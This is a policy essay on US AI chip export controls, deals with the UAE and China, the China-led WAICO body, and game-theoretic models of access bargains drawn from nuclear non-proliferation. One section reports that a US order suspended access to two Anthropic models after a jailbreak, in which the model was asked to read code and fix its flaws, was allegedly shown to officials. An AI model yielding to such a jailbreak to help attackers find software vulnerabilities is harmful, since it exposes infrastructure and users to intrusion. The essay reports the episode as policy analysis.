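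But the resemblance is mostly misleading. The trusted companies earned their status by their own conduct, and a Kenyan ministry that wanted more chips in the country would have had to hope that one of them chose to build there. Only the agreements between governments fit the definition of an access bargain, because only there would a state itself have accepted conditions and received something in return. Even then, the state would have received relief from a cap that the United States had just imposed. The rule gave middle-group countries no way to join the favoured group. The Carnegie Endowment wanted a replacement rule to correct this omission, partly because it gave the impression that Washington meant to shut out the Global South permanently.

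The rule was also weak because buyers had good reason to doubt that it would last. Making concessions in exchange for a higher cap is worthwhile only if the cap is likely to stay in place. In May 2025, shortly before most of the rule was due to apply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. A government that had made concessions in January for a higher cap would have found in May that the cap was gone and that its competitors had escaped it without conceding anything.

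### Deals in place of tiers

The Trump administration preferred to promote exports and negotiate individual deals. In July 2025 the president signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of American companies to propose complete packages of chips, models, software and security measures for foreign buyers. The government selects packages and supports them with diplomacy and public finance, such as export loans and guarantees.

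This could help countries that are allowed to buy chips but can't pay for them, because they may be able to borrow the money. But the program's purpose is to sell American technology. It does not require recipients to promise to restrain AI development, and companies decide what to offer and to whom. A poor country has no claim to a package and will probably not get one if no consortium sees a market there.

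The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a state gaining easier access to chips in return for commitments that help stop them from spreading. In July 2026 BIS moved it to a more favoured country group. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* (2026), the reasons included its status as a major US defence partner, its support for American security interests and its commitment to implement its own export controls.

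However, Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the rule lets only named companies in the Emirates receive certain advanced chips without a licence. Global Trade Alert's database entry *Enhanced export licensing treatment for the United Arab Emirates* lists the new treatment as temporary, ending on 6 April 2027. If that is right, the Emirates have less than a year of improved access before the US government has to decide whether to renew it.

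Other countries would also find this example hard to follow. The Emirates are rich, buy in large quantities and are a military partner. Even so, the Biden administration took months to help settle an arrangement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and it never reached a broader agreement with the government. The Carnegie Endowment doubted in 2025 that American officials could negotiate dozens of such deals at once. Countries with less to offer would presumably wait longest.

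### The changing terms for China

China's access has changed more often than anyone else's. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the American limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed, in return for licences, to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

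In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a considerably better chip though still about eighteen months behind the best. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports could not reduce the supply available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold in the United States. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and the rules barred military use. A third party had to test the chips in the United States, and chips that entered the country on the way to China faced a 25% tariff.

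BIS defended the change on security grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia argued that a ban would leave the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers, who would use the revenue to catch up. Democrats in Congress replied that the chips would help China's military. Their objection has some force, because the government appears to be waiving a security restriction, the presumption of denial, in exchange for a 25% charge.

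Under these conditions, Washington obtained money, protection for domestic buyers and some assurances about end use, but no limit on the models that Tencent or Alibaba might train. The arrangement was not an access bargain over dangerous AI, because none of the conditions required China to restrain its AI developers.

The approvals led to few deliveries at first. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had delivered nothing, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as quoted in Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). A House committee later published figures showing that between December and May officials had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies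 had asked to ship, Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports. Almost a third were for four companies on a Pentagon list of alleged military-linked firms.

The Chinese government caused part of the delay by restricting H200 imports, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

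The episode shows that a restricted state does not always take the access it is offered. China had permission to buy hundreds of thousands of chips that its companies plainly wanted, and its government kept many of them out. The supplier's frequent changes to its terms were probably part of the reason, but China also has a chip industry to protect, which few other countries have.

### The rules in force in December 2026

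The current rules date from 19 November 2026, when the interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers, its programme for trusted data centres and its control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). It leaves a narrower system aimed at China.

| Destination | Does an advanced AI chip need a licence? | Review standard or main exception |
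|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Yes | Presumption of denial; case by case for some less powerful chips going to China and Macau |
| About forty other countries or fewer, including Vietnam and Saudi Arabia | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Presumption of approval; none needed for named parties |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes | None needed for recipients with a US headquarters or parent, if the exporter reports monthly |
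| Most other countries | No | Licence needed if a data centre gives restricted companies too much computing power |

The main change is in the last row. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could rent them in data centres abroad, and BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service. An exporter now needs a licence for any data centre, anywhere, that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule let a company import more than twice this amount as a small order, so the new threshold is below about 850 H100s.

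The controls also apply after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Kenya bought chips for local hospitals and later rented most of them to a Chinese developer, the change of use could require American permission. If the operator will not or cannot tell the exporter who its customers are, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before proceeding. Kenya needs no licence for ordinary purchases, but its data centres would have to screen their customers for the American government, with which Kenya has no agreement on the matter.

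The security argument for controlling rentals as well as purchases is good. A Chinese laboratory that rents ten thousand chips in Malaysia can train much the same model as one that owns them, so a control on purchases alone mostly affects where it trains. Smuggling also gets around purchase controls. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were never cleared for China. This evidence is indirect, but it supports earlier claims by American officials. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the new rule "sets everyone back in China", so at least one large buyer expects it to work.

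The law firm WilmerHale doubts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has legal authority for the entire rule. BIS itself supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. If a court narrowed the rule, foreign buyers would face yet another set of terms.

BIS added the five newly listed countries because it considers the risk of diversion too high. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary can designate more countries after consulting other senior officials. Under the exception for American companies, a US-owned data centre in Kuala Lumpur can import chips without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned one has to apply. The difference may be reasonable on security grounds, since BIS can more easily hold an American parent company to account. But a rule like this would be hard to defend under Article IV of the NPT,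 which promises peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination".

The controls track AI risk only loosely. The embargo list includes Haiti, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). None of these countries is seriously expected to build frontier AI. They are on the list because of arms embargoes, and being listed brings a presumption against exporting advanced chips to them. Negotiators of an AI agreement would at least have to consider whether a hospital or university in Haiti should be able to buy these chips.

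The rule also affects countries that want to make their own chips. Factories anywhere that use American technology may need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the chips' designer. Holland & Knight notes that designers based outside Taiwan and a list of allied countries cannot obtain one of the two forms of recognition. Israel is not on the list, so its designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

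### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Chips take time to ship and install, but they keep working even if relations with the supplier country worsen. Access to a model over the internet can end within hours, as it did for users of two American models in June 2026.

On 9 June, the American AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of the same class of model as Claude Mythos 5, which it had released only to a limited group because of that model's cybersecurity capabilities. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive that required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

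Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an American official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

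The directive cited national security but gave no details. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, quotes a reference to "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to US national security. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with forbidden tasks. The method was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it.

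The government could make a serious argument for suspending access. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software is useful to defenders and attackers alike, and only the safeguards keep it from the attackers. If officials had credible evidence that the safeguards could fail, each day of delay gave foreign intelligence services another day to exploit the model. Anthropic conceded that perfect protection against jailbreaks was probably impossible and that someone would eventually find a general one. Hosted access is also easy to restore, but nobody can undo an intrusion into a power grid or recover stolen secrets. This reasoning supported cutting access before investigating, and including allied countries, since a hostile service can easily open an account through one.

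Anthropic replied that the evidence did not support such a drastic step. It had reviewed a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. Testers from the US and British governments and from private organisations had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 before its launch without finding a general bypass. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

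Anthropic probably had the stronger argument about the specific evidence, though it was an interested party and the government never published its side. Restricting access by nationality is also hard to justify, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The order as written would have let the American criminal keep his account while a hospital in Canada lost its own.

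The government first allowed a partial release to American organisations and later lifted the controls. By the G7 summit in France, shortly after the directive, President Trump was saying that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and the company and the White House were working on a way to judge how serious a flaw in a model is. RUSI reports that European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the summit but did not discuss the directive with them, so the governments whose citizens had lost access had little visible part in settling the matter.

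In Europe the suspension strengthened an existing argument for "AI sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. The European Commission had just announced measures to build up European computing infrastructure and AI tools, and a group of British companies had announced plans for a fully sovereign frontier model. Both must have been in preparation before 12 June, so neither was simply a response to the suspension. RUSI argues that the suspension gave such projects a new justification, because it showed that even users in allied countries could lose a frontier model overnight. It expects developing countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which nobody can switch off from abroad.

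Foreign governments had never agreed to conditions of access, so they had not broken any, but they also had no procedure for regaining access. The November repeal of the model-weight control gives them little extra protection, because that control covered the transfer of weights, while the June directive stopped people from using models whose weights they had never held.

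## The case that states will not accept limits without access

A government can impose export controls without other governments' consent, but a treaty requires their agreement. Many writers on AI governance doubt that states would agree to stay behind in AI without getting something in return. In the weak form of this view, a promise of access makes states more likely to join an agreement. In the strong form, most states would refuse to join without that promise. Supporters appeal to fairness, development and national self-determination, and also argue that an agreement with few members may not work.

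### Fairness, development and self-determination

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. One of its examples is the obstetric forceps. The Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, developed them in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while mothers and babies elsewhere died in difficult births.

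Their five arguments appeal to human rights, beneficence, the luck of where people are born, the collective effort behind all knowledge, and the injustice of global economic institutions. The first draws on Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to share in "scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed that provision in 1948 because they thought economic development required access to science. Twenty years later, Latin American states pressed for firmer promises in the NPT.

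The standard requires that people actually benefit, so a right not to be hindered would fall well short of it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that the human rights argument may not yet cover most uses of AI, since few people need AI to secure their basic rights. They also concede that the argument loses force once people's basic needs are met.

However, a person's claim to benefit from AI doesn't depend on what their government has agreed to, so it is an awkward basis for an access bargain. If a patient in Sudan has such a claim, she still has it when Sudan refuses to sign, and a supplier that reserves the technology for members wrongs her. A bargain is better based on a narrower idea of fairness, that a state that gives up more than others should get something in return. The General Assembly's 1965 principle of an acceptable balance between nuclear and non-nuclear powers reflected this narrower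 idea.

The development argument is that limits on AI could also limit economic growth. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and that only 17% of the targets under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals are on track for 2030. AI could help, but countries with few computers and poor internet access may benefit less. It could also hurt many poorer countries, because cheap automation would erode their advantage in labour-intensive work.

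Estimates of how much growth is at stake differ enormously. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could enlarge sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4% over the next decade in the right circumstances. The World Bank suggests that AI could compress a hundred years of progress into ten for poorer countries that soon fix their electricity supply, internet access and shortages of trained people. A government that accepted the IMF estimate would have only a modest reason to insist on access, but if it believed the World Bank's, it would probably refuse almost any limit that endangered its access.

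Self-determination is a separate concern because a country can benefit from AI without having any control over it. Dennis and colleagues define technological self-determination as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs, without undue outside control. They warn that benefit sharing can reduce it. If a country plans its hospitals around a foreign model and the supplier withdraws it, the country may be worse off than if it had never had the model. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly access can end.

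Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are more sceptical still. They see benefit sharing as part of the rivalry between the United States and China, much like foreign aid. They point to global health, where developing countries have given researchers access to genetic resources but have usually failed to get the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. They want countries with bargaining power to make their own demands. Their main candidate is India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote. It could ask for both frontier AI and the means to develop it at home.

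An agreement to stop the spread of frontier AI could offer states the use of finished systems, and some ways of doing so are safer than others. But it could hardly give them the ability to build such systems, because that is exactly what it would restrict. Dennis and colleagues argue that making access conditional on not developing competing models could also undermine the independence a recipient hoped to gain. A government that cares mainly about self-determination might therefore reject even a generous access bargain.

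### When a state would join

The practical argument for access is that limits need wide participation. A limit on training frontier models works badly if developers can move to a country that has not accepted it, or rent chips there. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by Chinese and British academics, argues that export controls and "technological blockades" make countries less able and less willing to take part in AI safety governance. The claim is plausible, but also convenient for China, the main target of those controls.

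A simple condition helps to show how much access might matter. It is only an illustration, and the numbers that follow are made up. Suppose a state joins an agreement when:

*s* + *a* + *p* > *c*

Here *s* is the security the state gains from its own membership, *a* is the value of the access that only members get, *p* is the penalty for staying out, and *c* is the burden of accepting the limits.

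The condition leaves out *S*, the safety a state gains from other states' restraint, which may be the agreement's largest benefit. Kenya gets *S* + *s* + *a* − *c* if it joins and *S* − *p* if it stays out. *S* appears in both because a catastrophe that the members prevent doesn't happen in Kenya either, whether or not it joins, so *S* cancels out of the comparison. A government can therefore believe that an agreement is vital for the world and still do better by staying out while others accept the limits.

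The one exception is that some states might restrain themselves only if this particular state joined. The safety from their restraint would then depend on this state's decision, so it belongs in *s*.

| State | *s* | *c* | What *a* + *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI industry | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Middle power with AI ambitions | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Leading power, if its rival's restraint doesn't depend on it | 3 | 15 | 12 |
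| Leading power, if its rival will hold back only when it does | 20 | 15 | Nothing: it joins anyway |

A state without an AI industry gives up little except the option of building one later, so a small benefit is enough to persuade it to join, provided it can use that benefit. Training and subsidised use of good models might be worth more to it than the option it gives up, but permission to buy chips it can't afford might be worth less, in which case it would stay out.

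The middle power is harder to persuade. The limits would damage its companies and plans, a loss of 9 in this example, and its own restraint improves its security by only 2. If access to advanced chips is worth 8 to it, it joins, because the total gain of 10 exceeds the loss. If it can get chips almost as good elsewhere, access may be worth only 3, and the agreement also needs a penalty of more than 4 for staying out.

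Access matters least to the leading power, which already has the technology. Its decision depends mostly on whether joining changes what its rival does. The strong form of the view, that states will never accept limits without access, therefore looks wrong for the United States and China, which might accept limits for security alone or refuse them whatever anyone offered. It is more plausible for states whose restraint would not change what other states do.

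The condition also shows why withholding chips from non-members is the same lever as granting them to members. Take the middle power, to which chips are worth 8. If nobody outside the agreement could buy chips before, and members now can, then *a* is 8 and *p* is 0. If everyone could buy them before, and non-members now can't, then *a* is 0 and *p* is 8. The sum is the same, so the state joins in both cases. (Counting the chips as both a reward and a penalty would count them twice.)

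The two cases differ in how the state fares compared with before the agreement. Leaving *S* aside, in the first case it gains 2 in security and 8 in chips and loses 9, so it ends up 1 better off. In the second, it keeps the chips it already had, gains 2 in security and loses 9, so it ends up 7 worse off. It joins only because it would lose 8 by staying out. Both governments would sign, but the second would have much more reason to resent the agreement and look for another supplier.

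Access that non-members also get adds nothing to *a*, however valuable it is. Open-weight models are available to non-members, and so, in most countries, are ordinary purchases of American chips. Dennis and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries in January 2025, with exceptions such as China, Russia and Iran. An agreement would have to offer members more than this access, or take some of it away from countries that stayed out. Offering more costs money, and taking access away is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone should benefit.

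### Why a leading state might share

Dennis and colleagues treat growth and self-determination as broadly altruistic motives for sharing AI. They also list four strategic motives that would give the United States or China a self-interested reason to share.

One reason to share access to AI is to encourage states to adopt international safety standards. Countries may ignore common standards, or refuse to join an agreement, if they fear for their own AI industries. Offering access only to states that take part could persuade them to join and comply. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* is an example of such a scheme.

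Another motive for sharing benefits is to reduce racing. A state that expects a share of the money and useful technology from advanced AI loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to take risks to come first. Under both this motive and the first, states get access in exchange for restraint.

A leading state might share AI that protects everyone, such as tools for defending computer networks or detecting disease outbreaks. The United States already gives other governments, including China, data that helps prevent satellite collisions, because debris endangers its own satellites too. Making such help conditional on recipients accepting limits would be self-defeating, since the supplier is safer when more countries use it.

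Finally, a leading state might share AI to win partners, and could ask in return for diplomatic support or help in keeping chips from a rival. Dennis and colleagues cite a US partnership that pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which names shared benefits as a principle. Such sharing can bring a country into one camp without limiting its AI development. It may also make a global agreement harder to reach, if the camps compete to offer access on easier terms.

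### Stafford and Trager's model of a technology race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models the racing motive mathematically, using two states: a leader and a laggard that starts at least one discovery behind. In each period, both states decide whether to pay for research. Research has some chance of producing a discovery and some chance of causing a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states.

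Each discovery brings ordinary economic benefits. The two states split the benefit of knowledge they both have, and the leader keeps all the benefit of what only it knows. Any new discovery at the frontier may also be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains and the loser suffers a loss in every later period. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI. At the end of each period, the state that is ahead can share some of its knowledge.

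The leader and the laggard can race, but under some conditions they can also keep to a deal. The laggard does no research, and each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays constant. The leader does not have to share anything once it reaches transformative AI. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts research, co-operation ends for good. The deal needs no outside enforcement because the prospect of a race deters both sides from breaking it.

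The leader is guaranteed to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents, since only the leader experiments and it shares only what it has already tested.

Whether the leader and the laggard both prefer this deal to a race depends on how far apart they are. Where ordinary AI is moderately valuable and the stakes of transformative AI are high, the gap must be neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, the deal works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader would rather keep its knowledge, because it will probably win anyway.

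The deal can fail for other reasons too:

- **Ordinary AI is too profitable.** Above a certain value, at least one side prefers to race at every gap, because each discovery is worth so much by itself.
- **Losing would cost the leader too little.** In the same example, when Stafford and Trager cut the cost of losing from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap.
- **The laggard could profit from secret research.** A leader that expects this never starts sharing. For some values, though, the laggard does better by keeping to the deal even when nobody can monitor it.
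- **The laggard can't see what the leader has discovered.** The leader can then share on a fixed schedule, but if it runs out of discoveries to share, the laggard can't distinguish bad luck from cheating, and the deal collapses.

Sharing may also be unnecessary. If ordinary AI is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any inducement.

Stafford and Trager also ask whether the leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. In some cases only payment works. In others payment fails but sharing knowledge works, because a laggard that receives only money falls further behind with each discovery. Eventually the leader has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree to stop its research. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader keeps having a reason to honour the deal.

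This is probably the best argument for sharing technology rather than money, but it applies only to states that could plausibly compete. In the model, a leader shares technology to stop a laggard from overtaking it or causing accidents through its own research. Kenya poses neither risk, so the leader has no reason in the model to share with it, and the countries with the strongest development claim to the technology are left with the least bargaining power.

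Under the deal, the laggard stops while the leader continues alone until it reaches transformative AI, so the dangerous technology still gets built. A rival that feared how the leader would use it might not accept any amount of ordinary technology in exchange. Stafford and Trager accept that a total ban on research may be better for the most dangerous technologies, and they draw no firm policy conclusions. They present the NPT as a real example of this kind of bargain, but the scholar Dane Swango rejects that reading.

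Keeping the gap constant is important because help that lets a laggard catch up could increase the danger to everyone. In a related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Dennis and colleagues similarly conclude that some kinds of sharing might draw a state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

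### What governments asked for at the United Nations

Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the UN General Assembly debate in September 2026, said that 128 delegations had addressed AI, compared with five in 2022. According to The Straits Times, many of them asked who designs AI, who benefits from it and who bears the risks.

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told a Security Council session that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or recipients of standards they had not adequately helped to shape. Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize said that well-governed AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services, but poorly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on foreign technology and rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted developing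 countries to have an equal voice on AI, as on climate change.

These speakers wanted a say in the rules at least as much as they wanted technology. In the joining condition, a say would mostly lower *c*, because a government that helps write the limits can remove the ones that would hurt it most. A say may also be easier to grant than chips. The MIRI draft lets the Executive Council amend the agreement without other members' consent, so it would do badly by this standard even if it came with generous access.

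The Straits Times quotes no speaker who offered to limit their own country's AI development in return for access, or who threatened to reject limits without it. President Trump told the same assembly that warnings about AI were vastly overblown. The United States was not proposing a bargain either, since a government that sees little danger has no reason to offer others access in return for restraint.

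### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than these speeches by creating an institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

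Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The number of founding members later reached 38, and China was the first to ratify, according to *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* in the Italian newspaper La Verità.

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the aims of the organization (WAICO) as promoting international co-operation and governance, and ensuring that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". A summary by RCC, a regional communications body, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the objectives, and common technical standards and support for open-source AI among the functions. Neither account mentions limits on what members may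 develop or inspections they must accept. Common standards could become limits later, but as described, WAICO offers co-operation without asking for much restraint.

China's pledges are fairly modest. President Xi Jinping announced them in Shanghai the day after the signing, as WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reported:

- 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes for developing countries over five years
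- AI application centres with six groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
- use of MAZU, an AI-powered weather-warning system, for 30 countries

The training would provide ten places a year per country if it were spread over a hundred countries. MAZU could save lives, and countries without an AI industry could benefit from it. But the list doesn't include a fixed quantity of chips or computing power, which a middle power would probably want most.

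Xi also did not clearly reserve any of this for members. He offered the training to developing countries in general, and the regional groupings include many states that have not signed. If a country can have the training without joining, the training adds nothing to *a*. Membership may still bring influence, goodwill in Beijing and an early claim on later programmes. It also seems to restrict states very little, so they don't need much of a reward to join.

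At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an official from Iran, a member state, called for fair, non-discriminatory and affordable access for all countries to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. He blamed "unilateral coercive measures" for widening the gaps between countries. He also wanted the world to counter military uses of AI, citing their use by the United States and Israel in their war against Iran. In his reported remarks, he demanded access and demanded that others show restraint, but did not offer Iranian restraint in exchange.

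On this evidence, developing countries are asking for access and a voice, but they have not made either a condition of accepting limits. They might still want something in return. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call, which promises little access, but the Call is not binding and requires almost nothing of them. No leading power has yet proposed a treaty that would restrict developing countries' own AI development, so they have had no occasion to set conditions. In the nuclear talks, Nigeria and Mexico pressed for specific changes when they had a superpower draft to amend.

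By the time such a draft exists for AI, WAICO may have changed what countries can ask for. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join, although many see the organisation as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI and chip supply chains from China. If the two remain rivals, an American-led agreement that offered training and AI services in return for limits would have to offer something better than what countries could already get from China without accepting limits.

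## The case that security interests and control of supply are enough

On the opposing view, an access bargain is optional. States might accept limits on AI because they fear what others would do if there were no limits, or because stronger states press them to. Most could not build frontier AI anyway, so their consent may not matter much. A supplier that needs another state's help can offer that state access without promising it to the rest.

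### Why states gave up nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, credits treaties, security guarantees, export controls, sanctions, military action and a norm against acquiring the weapons for limiting their spread. He does not include help with civilian nuclear power, which he mentions mainly as something that spread the ability to make bomb fuel.

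In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build a bomb fairly quickly. He did not want to, but the choice would depend on whether West Germany got one, and he hoped a great-power agreement would spare his government the decision. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats Sweden as a state for which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) alone was enough. Gibbons (2021), in *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, cites a 1962 United Nations inquiry that also pointed to reciprocity as a main reason to join such a treaty. In her view, the most important benefit of the NPT is knowing that neighbours and potential enemies will not acquire nuclear weapons.

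Allies protected by a superpower had less need for a bomb and more to lose by building one. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States repeated its security guarantees to allies that went without the bomb, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine two older explanations of the NPT, as a grand bargain that states joined willingly and as a cartel through which the nuclear powers kept others out. They argue that most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers to one with many and complied voluntarily, but that a few wanted the bomb regardless and the superpowers had to coerce them.

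Neither superpower wanted to restrain its allies alone. If Washington did so while Moscow did nothing, Moscow would benefit without any effort and might gain an advantage. So the two colluded, which was feasible only because there were few states to coerce. France and China had already shown the superpowers how troublesome a newly nuclear ally could be. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They report that the data support it and conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

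Civilian technology matters little in this account, because the voluntary members comply mainly out of a desire for a less nuclear world. But historians disagree about what caused the collusion. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), Leopoldo Nuti doubts that French and Chinese behaviour caused it, and gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States. His explanation changes the motive but does not deny that the collusion happened. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland raise a more serious difficulty in *A subtle call to greatness*. They argue that the rivalry between two superpowers gave hold-outs room to evade pressure, and that nonproliferation became much stronger once the Cold War ended. If they are right, this approach is poorly suited to a world with two rival AI powers.

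The superpowers wanted votes even as they colluded. Hunt's *The Nuclear Club* (2022) notes that Latin American and African delegations had enough votes in the General Assembly to matter when García Robles pressed for his changes.

### Verdier's model of treaties, deals and exclusion

Verdier's model explains why a single regime might use a treaty for some states, private deals for others and punishment for the rest. Each state without nuclear weapons has one rival. Let *z* be the strength of the rivalry and *k* the cost of a weapons programme. The state's payoffs are:

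| | Rival does not arm | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State does not arm** | 0 | −*z* |
| **State arms** | *z* − *k* | −*k* |

Arming leaves the state better off by *z* − *k* whatever its rival does. To prevent this, the superpowers offer a reward *a* for joining and threaten a penalty *p* for staying out. The state joins if:

*a* + *p* ≥ *z* − *k*

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the rivalry is 7 and a programme costs 2. If the penalty is 3, the superpowers must offer a reward of 2, but if the penalty rises to 5, they need not offer anything. Pressure can therefore replace access, as in the joining condition.

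However, pressure makes cheating harder to deter, because a member that joined without a reward has none to forfeit if caught. If half of all cheating goes undetected, the penalty must be 8 for a member that joined for a reward and 10 for one that joined under pressure. A coalition that forced states into an AI agreement by withholding chips would therefore need better inspections or harsher punishments than one that attracted them with rewards.

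The superpowers must also choose between one offer for everybody and a separate deal with each state. A treaty takes a single negotiation, but it has to pay every member as much as the most reluctant one requires. Separate deals pay each state only what it needs, and each takes its own negotiation. Suppose five states need rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and every negotiation costs 2:

| Method | Total cost |
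|---|---|
| One treaty for all five | (5 × 5) + 2 = 27 |
| Five separate deals | 15 + 10 = 25 |
| A treaty for the first three and deals for the other two | 11 + 6 + 7 = 24 |

The mixture is the least burdensome option. If the superpowers value the fifth state's restraint at less than 7, they do better to leave that state out. This comparison excludes the burden on them of punishing it.

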